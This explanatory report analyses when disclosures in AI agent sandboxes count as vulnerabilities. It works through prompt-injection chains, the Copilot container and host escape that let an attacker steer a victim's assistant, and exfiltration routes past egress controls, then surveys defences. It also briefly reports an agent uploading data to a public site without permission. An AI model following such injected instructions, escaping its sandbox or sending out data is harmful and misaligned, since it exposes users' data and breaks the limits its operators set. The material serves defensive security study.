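| A user lists an empty container | No | No | Yes | Yes | Harmless |
| A user opens another user's upload | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Theft |
| Injected text makes an agent read its owner's keys, with no outbound route | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the agent | No | No theft, but possible sabotage |
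| The same injected text, with open internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the agent | Yes | Theft |

A flaw can be a vulnerability before anyone finds a way to get data out. OpenAI was right to accept Rehberger's finding about custom GPTs in a shared container as a security flaw, because the GPTs had crossed a trust boundary. He had not shown a theft, which would also have required a way to get data out.

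### CVE, CWE and CVSS

Security professionals use three public systems to describe flaws. The CVE Program catalogues flaws in particular products and gives each one an identifier. CWE, which MITRE maintains, classifies the types of mistake that cause flaws. CVSS scores each flaw's severity.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A provider that let users read each other's uploads would violate an implicit policy even if it had never written the rule down, because everyone expects it to prevent this.

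Under the CVE rules, organisations that assign CVE identifiers, often the products' makers, should not treat behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The rules give an increase in an attacker's access as one example of such an impact. Users who list the contents of their own containers gain no new access.

Three of MITRE's CWE entries cover exposed information, and all of them depend on what the viewer is entitled to see. The broadest, *CWE-200*, covers products that expose sensitive information to someone "not explicitly authorized" to have it. *CWE-497* is narrower and covers system details, such as the path names of data files and the list of installed packages, when they reach people with less access to the underlying system than the product has. MITRE notes that debugging information of this kind helps an adversary "form an attack plan". The narrowest, *CWE-548*, is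 for a product that "inappropriately exposes" a directory listing.

A shop's website assistant that tells visitors where its server keeps customer files would fit CWE-497. Showing a ChatGPT user the paths in their own container fits poorly, since the user can run code there with much the same access as the agent. MITRE lists both narrower entries under "Broken Access Control", a category in the 2025 top ten web risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP therefore also treats an exposed listing as a problem of permission.

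MITRE discourages using CWE-200 to label real flaws because many people had applied it to any loss of confidentiality. If an attacker reads a file through a path traversal flaw, the useful label is path traversal, since that is what the developer has to fix.

CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. For a pure disclosure, where the attacker can't change or disable anything, the impact depends only on confidentiality, which is rated None, Low or High. According to *Confidentiality Impact to the Vulnerable System*, from CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, Low means that the attacker gets some restricted information but can't choose what, or that the loss is limited. High covers a total loss of confidentiality, and also a small disclosure with direct, serious consequences, such as an administrator's password. A listing would therefore usually be Low and a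 readable file of keys High.

The CVSS 3.1 base score adds a figure for how easy a flaw is to exploit to a figure for its impact, and rounds up to one decimal place. For a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, without a login, special conditions or help from a victim, and whose effects stay within one system, the exploitability figure is 3.89. A Low disclosure adds 1.41, for a score of 5.3, and a High one adds 3.60, for 7.5. If the attacker needs administrator rights, the exploitability figure falls to 1.23 and a Low disclosure scores 2.7.

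Exploit Intel's *CWE-548* page lists 53 published flaws under directory listing, with severity scores that include 2.7, 5.3 and 7.5. One of the flaws scored 7.5, in the web software Rack, is also labeled path traversal, so some of these flaws may involve more than an unwanted listing.

According to the *User Guide* from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, a score counts only the access an attacker gains from the flaw. Users who list their own containers gain no new access, so the score is 0. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) does not score such cases because, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics*, a flaw with no impact should not have a CVE record. *Vulnerability Metrics* also warns that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". The base score doesn't reflect what a particular owner keeps in the exposed folder or how likely anyone is to attack it.

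Stolen credentials often do most of their damage outside the system they were taken from. A GitHub token stolen from an agent's environment may seriously harm the token's owner without harming the agent's maker. CVSS 4.0 accounts for this by rating harm to other systems separately, on a similar scale set out in CERT/CC's *Confidentiality Impact to the Subsequent System*.

### OpenAI's bounty rule and Figueroa's objection

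OpenAI pays outside researchers for reports of security flaws. In July 2024 its bounty rules excluded code that runs inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox, which OpenAI called "an intended product feature". Researchers who thought they had escaped the sandbox had to submit system details as proof. To help them tell the difference, OpenAI published part of what they would see if they were still inside, including the name of the user account.

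Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* quoted the same wording in November 2024 and found it "significantly more useful" than the official documentation. OpenAI may have changed the rule in the two years since.

Figueroa, whose exploration of the container fell under this exclusion, disagreed with it. "They're not documented features," he said in Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*. He called the access "a pure design flaw" and thought the exposed information would eventually help somebody find a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the maker fixes it. OpenAI replied that none of this was a vulnerability or unexpected behaviour, and that the research contained technical inaccuracies.

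Figueroa was right about the documentation, as Willison's remark confirms. Documentation also matters to the CVE Program, which advises treating default settings as vulnerabilities if they cause surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, but allows an exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known. However, surprising behaviour isn't a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, and the container listing showed Figueroa only an environment that OpenAI had given him to use. He did not show that its internal folder held a secret.

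The knowledge files of custom GPTs are a harder case. They could be valuable and users could get them, so the only doubt is whether they were off limits. OpenAI's conduct doesn't settle this, because it warned makers about downloads but also tried to block them. The failure of that block looks like a vulnerability, since a maker who saw a download refused would reasonably think the file was protected. OpenAI based its exclusion on where the code ran, even though the harm depends on whose data the code can reach.

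Under the CVE rules, OpenAI's refusal doesn't settle whether a vulnerability exists. Others should accept a maker's decision that a flaw is a vulnerability, but they don't have to accept its denial. When a flaw is already public and the maker declines to assign an identifier, a higher body in the programme has to judge whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

The lack of a CVE record is also poor evidence that a hosted agent is safe. OpenAI (2025) says it generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its own servers, where users have no software to update. Its policy also excludes misconfigurations and "informational findings". A serious flaw in ChatGPT's container could therefore be found and fixed without receiving a CVE record.

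In March 2026 OpenAI started a second bounty programme for safety problems that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme accepts reports of injected text that hijacks a user's agent and leaks sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It also accepts reports of flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information. This partly answers Figueroa's objection, because researchers no longer have to prove a conventional software flaw for OpenAI to consider their reports.

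The 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor guide to danger. An injection that works 20% of the time would not qualify, but an attacker who sends it to ten people has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent.

A sandbox escape is much more clearly a vulnerability. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent. If a user had Codex work on a repository containing malicious JavaScript, that code could bypass the sandbox and run with the user's privileges. This would give the attacker access that the sandbox was meant to prevent, regardless of what the documentation said.

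### How OpenClaw rates tool lists

OpenClaw's developers view an agent that reveals its tools much as OpenAI does. In *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of a threat model based on MITRE ATLAS, they rate the remaining risk as low because "tools are generally documented". OpenClaw has no specific defence against questions about an agent's tools, and its developers suggest only that owners consider controlling which tools are visible.

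They rate extracting data from a session as a medium risk. OpenClaw keeps each sender's session separate, but everything inside a session is accessible by design. The difference between the ratings makes sense because a conversation may contain private information, while a list of standard tools is public.

The low rating is less convincing when an owner has added their own tools. Zenity's researchers learned by email about the tools in their copy of McKinsey's agent, information that a stranger would not find in public documentation. Even with such information, whether a theft would work depends on what the agent will do for a stranger.

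### When harmless disclosures add up

Attackers combine disclosures, which is the best argument against OpenAI's and OpenClaw's position. A path, a version number and a tool's name may each be harmless alone, but together they may be enough for a working attack.

In an example from MITRE, a web page fails to connect to its database and shows visitors an error message containing the path of its configuration file. A visitor can't open the file with the path alone. But if the site also has a path traversal flaw, the visitor can use that flaw to read the database password from the file, or perhaps replace the file with a malicious one.

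In terms of the four questions, the error message reveals where something valuable is. The file was valuable and off limits before the message appeared, and the traversal flaw makes it readable. Fixing that flaw stops the attack, while removing the path from the message only makes the attacker guess the location, which may take one try if a configuration file is in its default place.

The same is true of Amit's attack on the fictional travel agent Varda, where the missing payment check mattered more than anything the agent disclosed. Sometimes the details an attacker finds don't combine into a working attack. For example, researchers spotted a promising type of request in Gemini's sandbox but could not use it.

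A disclosure can be a vulnerability in its own right when secrecy is the protection. Many operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory, so that an attacker who finds a bug doesn't know which address to target. MITRE lists a real case in which software leaked a memory address and made this defence easier to bypass. Similarly, if a link opens a document for anyone who has it, the link serves as a password. A listing of such links is then a vulnerability because it gives access to the documents.

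The CVE Program advises counting conditions as a single vulnerability when they cause one only in combination. Flaws that a maker can fix independently should normally get separate identifiers. This keeps the catalogue tidy, but a maker who waits for someone to demonstrate the whole combination may leave an easily removed disclosure in place for years.

Figueroa's prediction has partly come true. Check Point later found a hidden way to send data out of ChatGPT's container, the same kind of environment he had explored. However, that flaw was a gap in the network restrictions, and hiding the folders would not have closed it. The argument for taking small disclosures seriously is that they make undiscovered flaws easier to find and use. How much easier depends on the flaw, so the argument justifies removing disclosures that serve no purpose but only weakly supports calling every listing a vulnerability.

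### Possible attacks and confirmed ones

Anyone reading an agent's source code can imagine many ways to combine disclosures and flaws into an attack, but some won't work. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that separates possible attacks from confirmed ones. The system is for authorised audits before release, so it can read all of the target's code.

Its first agent, the Analyzer, looks for routes from something an attacker controls, such as an uploaded file, to a harmful operation, such as running a command. Liang and colleagues call these routes "attack paths", meaning chains of events rather than file addresses. A second agent, the Exploiter, tries to carry out each attack on a running copy of the target, using only the channels an attacker would have. Separate software then checks whether the harm occurred, and the researchers treat the route as a hypothesis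 until that check confirms it.

The evaluation covered 72 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 12 open-source agent projects, including OpenClaw, LangChain and AutoGPT. Over three runs, the Analyzer found an average of 71.8% of the known routes, and the system both found and confirmed an average of 59.3%. In the first run, the system found 52 routes and confirmed 43 of them, or 83%.

The researchers had checked every vulnerability with a working attack before including it, so the other nine were real too. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the flaw is harmless.

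The 83% also doesn't measure how often the Analyzer's suspicions were correct, since it covers only routes that matched a known vulnerability. The researchers checked the accuracy of those suspicions for one project, OpenHands, where the Analyzer reported five candidates. Two were valid vulnerabilities within the scope of the test, one was a real security problem outside it, and two were false alarms. Five candidates are too few to give a general rate, but these results show why suspected attacks should be checked before they are counted as vulnerabilities.

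One AutoGPT flaw would get a yes on all four questions without any file listing. AutoGPT could copy code from a web address supplied by its language model, and it added its owner's GitHub username and key to the address before connecting. It accepted any secure web address, so if text led the model to supply the address of an attacker's server, AutoGPT would send the key there. The Analyzer traced the key from the owner's settings to the outside server. OpenAI's Codex, which the researchers tested for comparison, opened the file containing the flaw but did not report it.

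The results also show how much an attacker gains from knowing where a flaw is. The Exploiter succeeded in 88.0% of cases when the researchers gave it a description of the vulnerability and the goal of the attack, compared with 59.3% when the system had to find the flaw itself. That information is much more specific than a list of folders, and it was useful only because every target had a flaw.

Hiding names and locations made little difference to an attacker with the source code. For 20 of the vulnerabilities, the researchers renamed functions and variables, deleted the comments and moved the vulnerable files. The Analyzer's success rate fell from 71.7% to 68.3%.

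These rates vary a lot between projects. In the first run, the system succeeded on 19 of 22 vulnerabilities in GPT Academic, a research assistant, but on only 24 of the other 50. It used GPT-5.1-Codex, an OpenAI model well behind today's best, so the system would probably do better with a current one. An outsider attacking a closed product would not have the source code.

The system reported eight problems beyond the 72. In one, GPT Academic wrote conversations, including API keys, to a plain-text log. Liang and colleagues count this as a vulnerability. By the four questions, the log holds something valuable, but calling this a vulnerability depends on whether anyone who shouldn't see the log can open the folder.

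### Penetration tests of two commercial agents

Similar uncertainty appears in tests of commercial products. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two authorised attacks that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. The paper does not name the products. IBM sells AI and security services.

The first product was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone who could open a bug report could include instructions that were invisible on the page. When a repository's owner asked the assistant to look at the report, those instructions could make the assistant run commands on the company's server. The testers used this to connect the server to one of their own. They then found that the container could reach cloud storage with copies of the repositories that customers had connected to the assistant.

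Customers' private code is valuable, and someone filing a bug report was not allowed to access it. The testers had access to it and a connection to the outside. The development team had argued that owners who asked for a review were consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But owners could not consent to instructions they couldn't see, and they had no authority to grant access to other customers' repositories.

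A smaller disclosure, the detailed comments the assistant posted even when an injection failed, made such attacks easier to prepare. An attacker could use them to refine the wording on a private repository before approaching a real target. The testers had the product's source code, which sped up their work, but they thought a determined outsider could learn much the same from the assistant's behaviour.

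The second product let customers build their own agents and run Python code, so they were allowed to run code in the container, as ChatGPT users are. But the testers found things there that the company should have removed, including root certificates (files that help software decide which servers to trust), the addresses of internal services and details of the system.

Eykholt and colleagues write that these leftovers could help an attacker get further into the company's systems, but they describe no attack that used them. A root certificate is normally public, and it becomes dangerous mainly when its private key is stored with it. An attacker could use the internal addresses to locate services, but those services might not accept the attacker's requests. The leftovers are therefore only leads, and Eykholt and colleagues don't report any that they followed without success, so the tests can't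 show how often such disclosures fail to help an attacker.

The second product's storage was the more serious lead because it kept data after a container closed, creating a risk that one customer could open files left by another. The paper does not describe the testers opening a real customer's file. Being able to do so would have been a vulnerability, even though running code in the container was an intended feature.

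## Two examinations of the Microsoft 365 Copilot sandbox

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software that can read a user's email, files, calendar and chats. When a task needs calculation or a new document, it writes Python code and runs it in a sandbox. Two security companies examined that sandbox, one in 2025 and the other by early 2026. The programs they listed largely match, so they evidently saw two versions of the same design. Both gained full control of the container but found little they could do with it. The first company stopped there, while the second then built an attack that could let an outsider steer a victim's assistant.

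### Eye Security's examination in 2025

*How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) reports that Microsoft added the sandbox in April 2025 without announcing it. Bernard works at Eye Security, a European company that sells security monitoring and cyber insurance. Copilot sometimes refused to explore its own environment but usually complied. Its output showed that code ran in Jupyter under an ordinary Linux account and that uploads went into /mnt/data, as in ChatGPT. The container had no outbound internet access. It contained a web proxy, but Microsoft had left the setting for outgoing connections off.

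This examination mapped the sandbox well, but there was nothing in it to steal. The files were Microsoft's standard setup, and users could already run code there.

*Exploring Copilot's Linux Sandbox*, an earlier post about the same exploration, mentions a script that ran with administrator rights but dismisses it as a way in. Bernard later found a mistake in that script and used it to take full control of the container.

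Bernard said that gaining full control had achieved "Absolutely nothing!" The administrator's folder was empty, the logs held nothing of interest, and Microsoft had patched every known way of breaking out. Full control would probably have added little in someone else's session either, because ordinary code could already read the victim's uploads and there was still no known way to send them out.

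Eye Security reported the flaw on April 18. On July 25 Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and rated it moderate, and that it would not pay a bounty. Microsoft's *M365 Bounty Program* limited awards to flaws rated important or critical. Microsoft rates the severity of flaws in its online services mainly by the data an attacker could reach, and also considers how easy the attack is. For example, a flaw that shows a user non-sensitive data without permission is moderate, while one that exposes another customer's sensitive data is critical.

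Techzine's headline, *Critical vulnerability discovered in Copilot Enterprise*, overstated the flaw Bernard had found, and Microsoft assessed it correctly. The flaw was real, because an ordinary account should not be able to gain administrator rights. But judged by the first of the four questions in the previous section, exploiting it gave access to nothing of value.

### A rented copy of the sandbox

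Ori Lahav mapped the sandbox again for Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of the data backup and security company Rubrik. The resulting report, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026), describes an environment that at first seemed well defended. It had no internet access, and its proxy refused every request. Lahav could not reach other Copilot sessions, from either the same account or a different one. The programs Lahav could identify ran as the same ordinary user as Lahav's own code, so taking them over would have gained nothing.

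Two details in this map became important later. The upload folder was on the disk of the host, the machine that runs the container. A local service that Lahav could not identify also answered every request with "not found". Lahav tried a few addresses on it by hand and gave up.

Lahav then gained full control of the container through a different flaw from the one Bernard had used. Lahav concluded that this "isn't impactful on its own", but it let Lahav watch the container's network traffic. The traffic showed that Copilot's code was running on Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a service Microsoft rents to anyone who needs to run untrusted code. Lahav rented a session and found the same environment, including the same flaw.

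Microsoft had already published this connection. AnthonyChu (2024) announced in *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more* that Microsoft Copilot used more than 400,000 of these sessions a day. In 2025, Bernard had also seen a path on the host containing the name "legion", but had no particular reason to think the name mattered. jennylaw (2024) had explained in *Project Legion*, another Microsoft blog post, that Legion was the infrastructure beneath dynamic sessions, which powered Copilot's code feature. Neither post names Microsoft 365 Copilot, but anyone who suspected the link could have rented a session and compared it with the Copilot sandbox.

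With a rented copy, Lahav could use ordinary testing tools and no longer had to work through Copilot. The unidentified service was also in two related products, Azure Container Apps and Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), which companies use to run large numbers of containers. It was therefore part of infrastructure that these products shared.

Lahav tried millions of addresses on the service from a rented container and found one that worked. This took minutes, according to *Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, an attendee's notes on Lahav's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The earlier search arithmetic suggests that the lack of a listing hardly slows an attacker who can guess that quickly.

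### From a local service to the host machine

The service stored configuration files under names chosen by the caller. Lahav found that it didn't restrict those files to its own folder, which is a path traversal flaw. But Lahav could not see where the files went or what they contained, and could not replace existing ones. Lahav summed up the results as "Cool findings, no value", and the project went on hold for about a month.

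Lahav made progress again by looking at the service's errors. The service responded differently when a file already existed, so Lahav could test for well-known file names. One of the files Lahav found belongs to the setup of a cloud virtual machine and would not normally appear in a container, which showed that the service was writing to the host.

Lahav still could not choose what it wrote. Further weaknesses in the service, along with the upload folder that both the container and the host could use, removed that limit. Lahav could then run code on the host with administrator rights.

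After escaping the container, Lahav looked for other customers' containers on the machine and found none. According to Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, each session is isolated by Hyper-V, the company's technology for separating virtual machines. Lahav probably remained inside the virtual machine, and other customers' data stayed out of reach.

However, the host had an internet connection, because Microsoft had blocked outbound traffic only from the container. An attacker could now send out any document that Copilot placed in the sandbox. Lahav found this "a little underwhelming", because most of a user's email and files never enter the sandbox.

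About a week later, Lahav realised that the connection could also carry messages in. An attacker could send requests to the victim's Copilot and read the answers. Copilot would carry out the requests with the victim's permissions. In the example shown at Black Hat, the attacker asks about the victim's calendar, learns of a meeting about acquiring a company, and then asks about that company. This could continue until Copilot reached its limit on turns. The attacker didn't need a listing of the victim's files, because Copilot could search them.

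The attack could start with any prompt injection that Copilot followed. In Lahav's demonstration, the victim uploads a routine-looking business document with hidden instructions, but Rubrik says an email or link could also deliver them. Lahav developed the attack on their own Copilot. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Lahav recorded the demonstration, so the recording uses a simulated internet connection, though Rubrik says the rest is real. The recording therefore doesn't prove that the whole chain worked, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw that gave control of the host, which was the most important part.

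| Stage | What the researcher had | What it was worth by itself | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye Security, listing | Files, processes and settings | A map of a standard setup | A flaw |
| Eye Security, full control of the container | Every file in the container | Nothing | Anything valuable, and a way out |
| Rubrik, listing | A similar map, with one unexplained service | Nothing | A flaw |
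| Rubrik, full control of the container | The name of the Azure product | A copy to study | A flaw that reached outside the container |
| Rubrik, flaw in the service | The ability to create files in an unknown place | Nothing | The location, and control over the contents |
| Rubrik, full control of the host | An internet connection | Documents that entered one session's sandbox | The victim's other data |
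| Rubrik, two-way connection | Control of the victim's assistant | Email, files, calendar and chats the victim could read | Other customers' data |

### The $48,000 flaw

Lahav reported the container flaw and the host flaw on February 10, 2026. Microsoft fixed the first on March 19 and the second in mid-April, and paid $48,000 for the second. On June 9, it published the host flaw as *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. It scored the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and rated it critical on its own scale. The score partly reflects the broken boundary between container and host, and would be 7.8 under the CVSS 3.1 formula if the flaw's effects had stayed within one system.

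The advisory covers AKS and doesn't mention Copilot, so a search for Copilot's vulnerabilities could easily miss it. It describes an attacker who can already run an untrusted container with access to the host's network. AKS customers had to install the update themselves. Microsoft knew of no attacks that used the flaw, and neither did CISA as of June 10, according to MITRE's *Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

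Rubrik's publicity makes the attack sound simpler than its technical report does. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), an article for business readers, calls it "relatively easy to do". That may be true of using the finished attack, but developing it required several flaws and a rented copy of the sandbox, and the work made no progress for a month.

In SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026), a Rubrik-sponsored interview, the head of Zero Labs said that reaching Azure's backend gave "basically free access" to a customer's files. According to the technical report, however, the host gave access only to what entered the sandbox, and everything else had to come through the victim's Copilot. Rubrik was launching products for managing AI agents at the same conference.

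### What the clues were worth

Most of what the two researchers saw did not help them, including the software versions, the blocked proxy, the network settings and the local programs they could identify. The unexplained service looked equally unpromising, and it would not have helped either if Microsoft had built it to check who was calling it and where it wrote.

Hiding the service from Copilot's users would not have protected it for long, because it was also in products that anyone could rent. Fixing the service removed the danger whether or not users could see it. Still, Lahav would not have known to test the service without first mapping the sandbox.

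Microsoft could have made better use of the same clue. Lahav spent weeks working out what the service was, but Microsoft could presumably have looked it up. According to the attendee's notes, the service played no part in isolating the sandbox, so Microsoft had good reason to ask why untrusted code could reach it.

None of this makes the 2025 rating wrong, because Bernard had shown control of a disposable container with nothing valuable in it, and Lahav later judged the same kind of access the same way. But the rating covered one flaw, and anyone who took it as a rating of the whole sandbox would have been misled.

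It is also unclear whether Bernard could have found the host flaw. The CVE record lists AKS versions from 1.0 onwards as affected, which suggests the flaw was old, but 1.0 may just be a default entry. The record doesn't show whether Copilot's sandbox could reach the service in April 2025.

Under Microsoft's bounty rules, rewards depend on the harm a researcher can demonstrate. This gives researchers a reason to keep looking after a finding that seems worthless, as Lahav did, but it can also delay reports. Lahav already had full control of the container when the month-long break began, but reported the container flaw only later, together with the one in the host, so it stayed open at least a month longer than necessary.

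The block on outbound traffic has since failed again. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three ways researchers used an email to make Copilot leak data. The attacks worked when the victim made an ordinary request that led Copilot to retrieve the email, even if the victim never opened it. One method sent the data out through code, even though Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outbound traffic. Microsoft fixed all three between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. Bernard's finding was worth nothing partly because the container seemed to have no way out, so anyone rating a similar flaw today would first need to retest that assumption.

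## Limiting and detecting reconnaissance

In 2025, full control of the Copilot sandbox gave an attacker nothing useful because the container held nothing valuable and had no known way out. Defenders can create similar conditions by leaving less in the environment, separating users and tasks, limiting which files the agent can open, and restricting where data can go. These measures all still work if the attacker knows the layout.

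In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team ranks such defences, mainly for coding agents on developers' machines. It calls three controls mandatory: restricting network connections, stopping the agent from writing outside its workspace, and stopping it from changing configuration files anywhere. It only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, although that would do more to limit reconnaissance. This order makes sense because reconnaissance gains an attacker little if they can't send out what they find or change anything.

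### Leaving less to find

A container starts from an image, a stored copy of its files. A minimal image has only what the agent's tasks need. A minimal image would have left out the internal addresses and system details that IBM's team found in the second product it tested.

If a task needs a program that a minimal image leaves out, the agent has to give up or install it, and installing it usually requires a network connection. A minimal image can still contain secrets inside the files it needs, as Gemini's sandbox did.

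Short-lived containers limit what accumulates as an agent works, such as downloaded code, cached logins and files from earlier projects. NVIDIA suggests either destroying the environment after each task or command, or rebuilding it on a schedule, for example weekly. A weekly rebuild is more convenient but can leave seven days of work for an intruder to read. With a new container for each task, the agent has to download its packages again, and the user loses any intermediate files not saved elsewhere. Neither schedule stops an attack that finishes within one task, as the theft from Claude Cowork did.

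Keeping credentials outside the environment protects what thieves want most. The sandbox starts with few or no keys. When a task needs access to a service, a separate program called a broker issues a token that works only briefly and, ideally, only for that task, so a stolen token soon becomes useless.

However, an attacker who controls the agent can still use the token while it is valid. If the token lets the agent read a code repository, the attacker can make the agent read it. Someone also has to decide which permissions each task needs, and not every service offers tokens limited to those permissions.

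NVIDIA warns that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls. This warning supports Pearl's side of the dispute with NVIDIA over NemoClaw.

### Separating users and tasks

If every user and task has a separate container and storage area, an agent cannot use a path from one to reach anything in another. OpenAI took this approach when it fixed the container that custom GPTs had shared.

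The agent loses easy access to earlier work. Someone who asks for "the same chart as last month" has to supply last month's file again or approve a transfer. ChatGPT Work avoids this by giving up some of the separation.

Separate containers on one machine usually share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose them all. NVIDIA therefore recommends a virtual machine with its own kernel, and considers the extra delay often small compared with the time spent waiting for the language model. This kind of isolation probably limited what Lahav could reach from the Copilot container. Storage needs to be separated too, because the next customer may be able to access files that outlast a container.

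Separation can't protect a confidential document when the same task requires an untrusted one. For example, a lawyer may need to compare a confidential merger draft with the other side's version, which may contain a prompt injection.

### Allowing only the folders a task needs

NVIDIA proposes four levels of file access. An organisation blocks its most sensitive paths, and users can't override this. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Administrators allow a few named exceptions, such as a key the task needs. For everything else, the agent has to ask the user each time, because an attacker could later exploit a saved approval.

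The operating system should enforce these rules. An agent's own software can check a command before running it, but it can't see which files a script then opens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 77 of them, a rule covered the agent's file tools but not its shell commands, so the agent could reach the same files through the shell.

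Strict limits cause trouble as well. In 41 reports the sandbox did not suit the work, for example because it blocked tests and builds or left important files exposed inside it. Some users turned the sandbox off in response to repeated prompts. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. These reports show ways that protections fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people mostly report things that go wrong.

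Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, to reduce both problems. It sits between the agent and the disk and grants access step by step. Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a program, and a malicious package in the project tries to read the developer's login key. YoloFS pauses the program and shows the developer which file it is trying to read. The developer can refuse once or make the refusal a lasting rule. Users don't have to predict every file a task will need, and the prompt names the key, whereas an ordinary prompt would show only a harmless-looking build command.

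YoloFS also holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the changes were still awaiting the user's review, so the real files were unharmed in all 11. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other.

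A second test used 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or reading a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS cut its average number of user interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. OpenAI's Codex, using its own sandbox, completed every task and also averaged 0.4 interruptions, matching Claude Code's average with YoloFS.

These results provide weaker evidence about theft than about damage. YoloFS can undo a deletion but not the disclosure of a key, so preventing theft depends on the user refusing the request that would expose it. The test software approved every request, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would refuse. In the tests, reading files outside the project required permission, but listing them did not. This spares users many permission requests, but it would let an attacker see sensitive file names, such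 as one that reveals a merger.

Limits on writing can also block legitimate changes. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested ways to protect an agent's memory file from tampering. Three operating-system controls blocked all six methods of changing or deleting the file, but they also blocked an update that the owner had approved. An agent that keeps notes between sessions would need a separate, trusted way to save them.

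### Restricting where data can go

Egress restrictions usually consist of a list of permitted destinations. NVIDIA recommends blocking every other connection unless the user approves it. It also recommends sending name lookups, which turn a site's name into a network address, only to trusted servers, because a lookup can itself carry data out.

This is the strongest single defence against planted documents because it can work even after the model has been fooled and the attacker has found the file. It can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts one of the cases that OpenAI began disclosing in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without permission, just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite.

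An allowlist also blocks legitimate work, such as researching a question across the open web or installing software from an unlisted source. If the agent often asks for permission, users may start approving requests without reading them. A short allowlist is practical for a narrow job, but it would make a general assistant like ChatGPT Work much less useful.

Data can still leave through a permitted service, as in the Cowork theft, or through a route the defender overlooked, as with ChatGPT and Copilot. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that researchers had found a flaw that let data leave Vercel Sandbox despite its list of approved destinations. The flaw was still unpatched at the time, with no known exploitation. Egress restrictions also do nothing against sabotage or an attacker who is the user.

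### Hiding paths

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learned how it worked, as long as the key remained secret. Security engineers now apply this principle to systems in general. People can replace a stolen key in minutes, but a design is the same for every user and hard to change once it is known. The folder layout of an agent's environment is part of the design, so under this principle the environment should stay secure even if the layout is known.

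The usual reply is that concealment still slows attackers down, and that every extra attempt may expose them. Both positions are right. Kerckhoffs's principle tests whether a system is safe at all, which is a separate question from whether concealment hinders attackers. If a provider's protection depends on keeping the path /mnt/data secret, it has already failed, because anyone with a free account can find that path.

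Concealment is more useful for details that differ between installations and that an attacker can't learn by practising on a copy, such as the names of a company's own tools, the projects in an employee's home folder and the addresses of internal services. It also helps when guessing takes a lot of effort, as with random file names in a folder that the attacker can't list. It helps very little once an attacker controls the agent, because the agent can find the files itself.

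Hiding the environment's layout also makes it harder for users to work out why an upload failed and for outside researchers to find flaws. It therefore makes sense to remove details that nobody needs, such as internal addresses in error messages, but not to treat this as a substitute for any other defence. A file name that reveals a diagnosis is a separate matter, because the name itself contains confidential information.

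### Google's alert for reconnaissance tools

Defenders may still detect reconnaissance that they fail to prevent. Google Cloud has an alert, "Local Reconnaissance Tool Execution", for AI agents that customers run on its platform. It fires when a process in the agent's workload runs a tool that can reveal network settings, running processes or attached file systems. Google rates the alert medium severity because an attacker may be probing for further opportunities.

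The alert gives the program's location, the arguments it ran with and the agent affected. Google tells customers to review the agent's settings and logs and to look for other alerts from about the same time that might show the activity was malicious "instead of a failure to follow best practices".

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, the service stores nothing about activity it doesn't identify as an incident. This protects customers' privacy, but anyone investigating a missed attack has to rely on other logs.

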